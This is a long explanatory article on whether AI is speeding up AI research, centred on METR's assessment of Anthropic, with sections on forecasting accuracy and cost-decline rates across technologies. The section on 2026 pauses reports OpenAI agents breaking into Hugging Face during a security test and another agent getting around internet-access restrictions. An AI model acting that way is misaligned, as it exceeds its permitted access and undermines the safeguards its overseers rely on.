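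Anthropic earlier published a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical description of its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, known as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

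If the unreleased models are excluded, one could still argue that Anthropic's scores jumped when the Mythos models arrived and then rose at the old pace. METR thinks the newer results make a lasting change in pace more plausible than a jump alone. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. This would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than the headline suggests.

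The result shrinks further, to 1.4, when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The true speed-up may be larger or smaller than METR's estimate. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's summary in German, lists signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and evidence that AECI had sometimes risen less than the models' practical effects. But the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note METR's warning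 that the acceleration might not extend to messier work.

### What the public cannot check

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in methods, and details of what might slow research down. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

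METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny reports two other details that bear on independence. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them harder to check, but argues that the missing details would help other companies speed up too. He promises Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

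His argument for secrecy is reasonable for a specific training technique but less convincing for something like an overall estimate of progress in methods, because a rival could learn very little from it about how to achieve that progress. Outsiders can currently examine the evidence for the 1.9 figure much better than the evidence about its cause.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. Compute would have to grow faster than before to make the trend steeper, because steady growth already helped produce the earlier trend. Anthropic can therefore keep increasing its compute at a steady rate without causing an acceleration.

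Its best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from using AI in research. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI, so AI makes the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

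Another researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. People still direct most of this research. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs that this might change.

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. A researcher who writes a program in a tenth of the time may still wait a week for the experiment to run, and the idea may not work.

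According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code that a typical engineer added to the company's software each day stayed about constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times its 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says the true gain in productivity was almost certainly smaller.

Kwa (2026), giving a personal view with which others at METR disagree, argues that the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. We can see how this might work by supposing that research needs equal parts of code and other work, such as choosing experiments, and that extra code can partly make up for less of the other work. One common formula is

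research output = √(code × other work)

With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But if code can't replace any other work, a researcher who spends half the day on code could at most double their output, even if coding took no time. They would have no use for more than twice as much code.

An eightfold rise doesn't fit that stricter case unless much of the new code is worth less than the old, which is quite possible. Kwa assumes that new code is as good and as concise as earlier code, but people keep code that is less useful when writing it takes almost no effort. One commenter on Kwa's post describes testing more product ideas now that code is easier to produce, while finding good ones about as often as before.

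Surveys are less reliable still. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their output. The median answer was fourfold, though The Decoder reports that the company thought the real figure was a bit lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold increase would make the AI as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely.

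METR had raised similar objections to an earlier survey. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and question wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic has also used its own models to rate how much of its AI research Claude leads. Its estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, with people still supervising the work. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, but half a year of self-assessment is thin evidence for that forecast.

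The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), sees no clear improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. Harder tasks could be hiding some improvement, but this evidence alone does not show that the pace has doubled.

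### Did Anthropic only catch up?

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for METR's result in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and because OpenAI then led the field, the industry's best score did too. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. That change is visible in released models alone.

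Each company has therefore sped up once. The industry's best score is not rising four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if reasoning models had doubled the pace and AI assistance had then doubled it again. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic simply started large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they were not yet good enough to have caused it.

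This explanation fits the public record well and would account for METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Its weakness is the timing, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The delay would have to be in how heavily the company trained its models to reason. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still judged AI assistance to be the main cause by October 2026. But it allowed for other large causes in late 2025, when Anthropic's scores began to rise faster. Reasoning training could have produced the first part of the rise, and AI assistance could have kept it going.

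The next year or two should help to separate these explanations. If late reasoning training was the cause, Anthropic's scores should now rise at a steady rate. If AI assistance was the cause, they should keep accelerating, and OpenAI's should accelerate a second time, since it has strong agents too. So far OpenAI's released models are close to the trend that began in 2024, but they may not show its current pace, because a company's best models can be months ahead of those it sells.

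### Could the acceleration feed on itself?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss the economics of this in a July 2026 note on a paper that models whether the feedback could sustain acceleration without outside help.

The basic condition is simple. Suppose that each doubling in the quality of AI makes research 2^φ times as fast, but also makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Then

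time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(β − φ)

If φ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the one before. With φ = 0.5 and β = 1, each takes 1.4 times as long, so the feedback fades even though AI speeds up research. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took six months, infinitely many would fit into about twenty months. That can't happen, because experiments take time and chip factories can't expand that fast, but progress could still be extremely fast for a while.

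METR's result doesn't show which value is larger. A company can double its pace by adopting a useful tool and then stay at the new pace. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That conclusion depends mostly on whether it does compound. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in methods, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this finding.

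Anthropic's safety rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for this kind of change. As Cotra describes it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

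The word "fastest" makes Cotra's claim less certain. METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that the company's early progress may have been unusually slow. If so, twice that rate could still fall short of the threshold.

Anthropic was already close to this line in the summer. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97, though Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the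 July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies also deliberately slowed some of their own work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI later stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it describes in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

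On 12 September, while METR was still working at Anthropic, Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive, asked the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

Short pauses barely show up in measures of progress. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's index rises by about half a point in two weeks. A six-month pause would flatten the line, but that wouldn't be evidence that AI had become harder to improve. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after announcing the September pause, though the launch date doesn't show when it trained the model.

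## Has AI moved faster than experts expected?

Forecasts of AI systems' test scores were mostly too cautious, as forecasts made before 2012 or 2024 often would be if progress sped up around those dates. Forecasts about self-driving cars, hospitals and programmers' work were more often too optimistic, as were the most famous predictions from the field's first decades.

Forecasts let us measure how fast a technology improved relative to expectations, but a technology that beats its forecast can still improve more slowly than one that falls short. For example, if forecasters expect a technology to improve by 2% in a year and it improves by 6%, it has beaten its forecast. If they expect another to improve by 300% and it improves by 200%, it has fallen short, but it has still improved about 33 times as much as the first.

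A single result above a forecast also proves little. Forecasters usually give a median, the value they think the result is equally likely to land above or below, so results should exceed about half of a good forecaster's medians. We need many results on the same side of the medians to conclude that forecasters misjudged the pace.

### Simon and Minsky

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the creators of the Logic Theorist, made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. Computers would also discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. The theorem took about as long, if we count the Robbins conjecture, a 1930s algebra problem that a program proved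 in 1996.

Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. He later said the magazine had misquoted him, so this prediction deserves less weight than the ones he and Simon published themselves.

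Simon had almost no record of improvement in chess programs to extrapolate from, because programmers had only just written the first complete one.

### The Dartmouth anniversary of 2006

By 2006 most researchers were much more careful in their predictions. That July, five of the ten participants in the original Dartmouth workshop came to its anniversary conference, AI@50. Hinton and Osindero gave one of several dozen talks there, the same month they published their method for training deep networks.

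The speakers disagreed about AI's future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that machines would pass the Turing test within 25 years. In that test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. John McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not certain by 2056. Trenchard More, another of the original participants, doubted that machines would ever match human imagination.

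In an informal poll at the conference, people predicted when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Reportedly, 41% of respondents chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Nobody can check these answers yet, because the 50 years end in 2056 and "every other aspect" may include feelings, which AI tests mostly don't measure.

Kurzweil's prediction looks better than his audience expected. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil has a bet on a stricter version of this test with two-hour interviews, which an AI that can fool someone for five minutes might not pass.

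### Go

In March 2014 the Go program Crazy Stone beat a strong professional, Norimoto Yoda, with a four-stone handicap. Its developer, Rémi Coulom, guessed soon afterwards that it might take ten years for a program to beat a top player on equal terms, though he said he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo did so two years later, when it beat Lee Sedol.

Only part of this surprise came from AlphaGo. Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year, which would have closed the four-stone gap by about 2018, two years after AlphaGo's win. Coulom's guess was six years later than this trend implied, but his caution was reasonable because extra computing power helped Go programs less as they got stronger.

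### School mathematics and the Olympiad

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for accuracy on each. His review, *AI forecasting one year in*, compares their forecasts for June 2022 with the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems for school students | 12.7% | 50.3% |
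| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, recognising images altered to fool a program | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH forecast was the furthest off. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected the odds of a right answer to double, but they rose about 14-fold. Bad luck with the date explains only part of the error. Developers published the 50.3% result on the day the forecast closed, and a day's delay would have made the forecast look much better, but the forecasters had not expected scores to pass 50% until 2025.

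Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were bad at forecasting. The website they used limited how much uncertainty they could express, which may explain part of the MMLU error. He had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety worked without those limits, yet the 2022 MATH result was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

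Steinhardt thought AI researchers would have done even worse, although he had no recorded forecasts from them. At least one person had told his group that the MATH problems were pointless because they were so far beyond what models could do. But a year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, he judged that the experts had done pretty well.

A larger contest in 2022 included 169 people. Some were experts in AI and other fields, and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

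| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

About one in fifty events given a probability of 2.3% should happen, so that miss alone could be chance. But the superforecasters gave these four results an average probability of only 9.7%. They were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not underestimating technology in general. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

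### Programming contests and time horizons

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI's progress on some tests. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

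This apparent five-year error rests on a test of only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment under the article. GPT-5.2 solved five, where the experts had expected about two. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one.

The panel made a similar error about METR's time horizon. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

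The experts' figure is close to an extension of METR's long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every 204 days. At that rate, it would grow from 1.5 hours to about 3.6 in the rest of the year. At the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2023, it would grow to 5.8 hours. The experts seem to have expected progress to continue at the long-run rate, without allowing for the faster pace of recent years.

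People who expect very fast progress have made better forecasts. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, half of the 421 participants thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the participants' median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human reference) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
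| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The SWE-bench forecast may have been impossible to reach without memorising the accepted repairs. The benchmark's faulty checks made it very hard for a model to score above 84% any other way.

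### Cars, radiologists and code

In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years, but it took Waymo eight years to open its first public service without safety drivers. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none at the end of 2020.

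Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. The ten years ended in November 2026. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, and radiologists' pay had risen sharply since 2016. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about reading scans and got the timing wrong. Even if a program reads scans well, radiologists still have other work, such as advising doctors and talking to patients, and hospitals have to decide who is liable for the program's mistakes.

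In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That spring Google said AI was writing well over 30% of its code, and by September nobody had published evidence of a share close to 90% across the industry. In October Amodei made the much narrower claim that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is a more useful test because it contains many predictions with specific dates. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its authors later graded the predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about eighteen months in reality.

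One of the scenario's authors says in a discussion at the AI Futures Project, the group that published it, that they overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. By late 2025 the speed-up was about as large as they had assumed for the start of the year. They wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In November 2026 the group published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references.

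Most of these disappointments concern how people would use AI, while most of the surprises concern test scores. Developers can raise a model's score by themselves, but to replace a driver or a radiologist, they also need the system to be reliable in rare cases and accepted by regulators, insurers and customers. Revenue is an exception, at almost twice the forecast in 2025, but people can start paying for a chatbot in a minute without replacing anybody.

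### Human-level AI in the AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016 AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, which it defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. To combine the answers, it fits a curve to each person's probabilities over time, averages the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. A separate question asks when all occupations will be fully automatable. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

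| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18 in only eight years. The biggest change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table has no row for 2019 because the researchers who ran that year's follow-up reworded many of the questions and changed the definition, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains.

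The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 the median researcher expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, but none could by then. The median researcher also expected a program to write a good school history essay in about ten years, and language models could do so in about seven. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023 researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune a language model by itself. This probably happened early, since the best model's average score on RE-Bench, which includes a fine-tuning problem, passed the human reference in 2025.

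### How far to trust the surveys

In 2023, the answers to the two main questions in the table were 69 years apart. They should have been similar, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could not be automated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives this gap as an example of framing effects, in which the wording of a question changes the answer. People's answers also imply later dates when they are asked how likely something is by a certain year than when they are asked in which year it will reach a certain probability.

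The answers to the two questions differ by much more than they have shifted since 2016, so neither date is very reliable as a prediction. The direction of the change is more believable, because both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. From 2016 to 2022, however, one date moved two years earlier and the other moved 26 years later, so the surveys show no clear trend before ChatGPT.

The definition of artificial general intelligence matters just as much. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected it in 2050, if it comes this century. The institute defined it as a system that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In October, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers using an easier definition, matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual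 tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but the wording alone could account for much of the difference.

Low response rates cast more doubt on the dates than on the trend. If people who expect fast progress are more likely to answer, every survey gives a date that is too early, but the changes between surveys are still informative. But the response rate halved between 2016 and 2024, so the kind of person who answers may have changed too. The researchers tested for this in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. The 2024 survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants.

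Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues in the group's *FAQ* that people underrate the surveys' methods because of misunderstandings. She notes that in 2023 the group began inviting researchers from six publication venues instead of two. The forecast dates moved most when the group made this change, which makes the size of that move less certain.

Surveying the same people more than once avoids the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025, and again nine months later, to rate on a ten-point scale how important AI would be by 2040. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Among all participants in the comparison, 15% raised their estimate by more than one point and 11% lowered it by as much. Most people who watched AI closely over those months were therefore not very surprised.

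### Do people remember only the surprises?

People tend to repeat forecasts that failed badly, so a list of famous examples can support either view. For decades the usual examples were Simon's and Minsky's forecasts, which made AI look slow, but a common one now is the Olympiad medal, which makes it look fast. Few people mention that programs fell short of the 2021 forecast on altered images.

A fairer count uses only sets of forecasts that people recorded in advance and later checked together. The 2021 contest, the 2022 tournament and the survey for 2025 together contain thirteen forecasts of test performance. AI systems clearly beat nine, fell short of two and came very close to the other two. These thirteen results are not fully independent, because two of the tests, MATH and MMLU, appear in both 2021 and 2022, and a model that does well at one kind of mathematics usually does well at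 others.

The choice of questions may also bias the count. People who design forecasting contests prefer hard tests with low current scores, which have more room to rise than to fall. But the forecasters knew the starting scores and could have allowed for this.

Experts with the same information can disagree so much that there is no single answer to what they expected. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. If the Clay Institute accepts the Riemann proof of November 2026, AI will have solved one of these problems fourteen years before that deadline.

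## Have other technologies improved as fast?

Few technologies have improved more than twofold a year for as long as two decades. By one estimate, the price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than any long-term rate recorded for another technology. But other estimates for AI are as low as 1.7-fold a year, and the cost of DNA sequencing also fell 13-fold a year for about eighteen months.

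### Putting unlike technologies on one scale

Nobody can directly compare the cost of a watt of solar capacity with the cost of a transistor, but we can compare how fast the two costs fall. For a cost that changes at a steady rate,

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt)

annual factor = e^(−μ)

If μ is −0.5, cost falls by 39% a year, which means a dollar buys 1.65 times as much each year. People often confuse the two ways of stating a rate. For example, a cost that falls by 50% a year has an annual factor of 2, but performance that rises by 50% a year has a factor of only 1.5.

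Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for falling costs on 62 technologies. They pretended to stand in a past year, forecast later costs from the data available then, and checked the forecasts against what happened. The best formula was Wright's law, which an engineer proposed in 1936:

cost = a × (total units produced so far)^(−w)

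Under Wright's law, costs fall because people make more of something, not because time passes. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because total production usually grows exponentially, in which case both predict the same steady decline. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than assuming a steady yearly rate of decline.

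The difference matters for comparisons with AI. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts a product's cost by 20%. If total production doubles every year, cost falls by a factor of 1.25 a year. If it grows tenfold a year, cost falls by a factor of 2.1, even though each doubling still cuts it by 20%. A very high yearly rate of improvement can therefore reflect very fast growth in production.

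### Typical rates and the fastest ones

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collected costs for 66 technologies, from beer to disk drives. Thirteen showed no statistically significant improvement. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and nuclear electricity in the United States generally became two or three times more expensive. Most of the chemicals and household goods that improved got 2% to 12% cheaper a year.

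Computer hardware improved much faster. Transistors improved by a factor of 1.65 a year over 38 years, and hard disks by 1.8 a year over 20. DNA sequencing improved fastest, by a factor of 2.3 a year over 13 years.

Farmer and Lafond also found that when costs fall quickly, they also fall unevenly. The yearly change in the cost of sequencing varied so much that, even with 13 years of data, estimates of the long-run rate of decline range from about 1.4-fold to 3.7-fold a year. AI has a shorter record, so its long-run rate of improvement is probably even less certain.

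Most technologies have no long cost record at all. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated rates from patents instead. They sorted 97% of American patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015 into 1,757 groups, each covering one function and one body of knowledge. They then calculated how central each group's patents were, meaning how often they lay on the chains of citations that connect other patents. Among 30 technologies with measured rates, those with more central patents had improved faster. This gave them a formula, shown here without a small correction:

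k = e^(6.22X − 4.97)

X is the group's average centrality, from 0 to 1, and the group improves by a factor of e^k each year. Singh and colleagues report k as a percentage. It averaged 19.2% across the groups, which means improving by a factor of about 1.2 a year, and it was below 12.5% for more than 60% of them. Only 201 of the 1,757 groups had a k above 36.5%, the figure they use for computer chips. The slowest group, devices for removing hair and wrinkles, had a k of 1.9%.

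The 20 fastest groups all involved software. The management of computer networks ranked first, with an estimated 228.8%, or an annual factor of nearly 10. That is close to some of the estimates for AI, but it was calculated from a formula and nobody has measured it directly. The formula is also very sensitive at the high end. The annual factor would be about 23 if this group's centrality were 0.05 higher, and about 5 if it were 0.05 lower. As Singh and colleagues note, researchers have rarely measured long-run improvement in software, so there is little to check the estimate against.

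### The price of a fixed level of AI ability

The closest equivalent for AI is the price of getting work of a given quality from a model. Developers charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes.

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and answers half the questions on a test correctly. A year later it still costs $10, but its developer also sells a better model at that price, and a rival sells a small one for $1 that answers half the questions correctly. The original model's price hasn't changed, but the lowest price per token for a model that gets half the questions right has fallen tenfold. Averaging over all the models on sale, adjusting for their ability, will give a figure in between. If the small model also writes five times as many tokens per answer, the cost per answer only halves.

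These choices explain most of the disagreement among published estimates. An early series from Epoch AI tracked the lowest token price at which a model reached a given score. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the rates for other scores and tests ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were all recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

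In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used. For the models that offered the best score for their cost, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They also left out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and included nearly ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI had.

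They also found that new abilities got cheaper much faster than old ones. The cost of reaching the highest range of scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. One possible reason is that the first model to reach a new level is usually large and expensive, so developers have more room to cut costs.

Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models to separate the effect of better methods from that of cheaper chips and thinner profits. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of the computing. After adjusting for the falling price of hardware, they found that the remaining gain was about threefold a year, close to the older estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency in training.

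*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September 2026 article by Epoch AI, puts the fall in AI's cost at 13-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman give the same figure for the cost of completing tasks since 2023, based on the cheapest way to do a task across different models, amounts of reasoning and token limits.

The lowest estimate, an average over the whole market, comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with an ability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks. At constant ability, the price per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, an annual factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4).

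Half the change in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025. New models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index in those months, while the prices of existing models hardly changed. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Epoch AI's rate is roughly what a customer would save by always switching to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's is closer to what an economist needs to measure inflation. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell, but this is only weak evidence against the 13-fold estimate, because Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models in Emberson and Roodman's data that were the cheapest for their ability.

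### The rates side by side

For the other technologies, the best sources are long official or academic series. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared computing performance from nineteenth-century hand calculation to the computers of 2006. He found that it improved between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold, depending on the standard used. There was little progress before the Second World War. In a 2001 version of the paper, he estimated that performance had grown 55% a year since 1940.

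America's National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome since 2001. The cost fell from about $95 million that September to $7.1 million in October 2007, $340,000 a year later and about $500 in 2022.

| Technology | Measure | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | cheapest way to complete a task | since 2023 | 13 |
| AI | cheapest token price for a given score | three years to 2025 | 9 to 900 |
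| AI | cost of a given benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| AI | average list price, adjusted for ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| DNA sequencing | cost of a genome | October 2007 to October 2008 | 21 |
| DNA sequencing | cost of a genome | 2001 to 2022 | 1.8 |
| Computing | performance for the money | 1850 to 2006 | 1.2 |
| Computing | performance for the money | 1940 to 2001 | 1.55 |
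| Solar modules | price per watt | 1956 to 2013 | 1.15 |
| Optical fibre transmission | estimated from patents | 1976 to 2015 | 1.6 |
| Network management software | estimated from patents | 1976 to 2015 | about 10 |
| Average of 1,757 technologies | estimated from patents | 1976 to 2015 | 1.2 |

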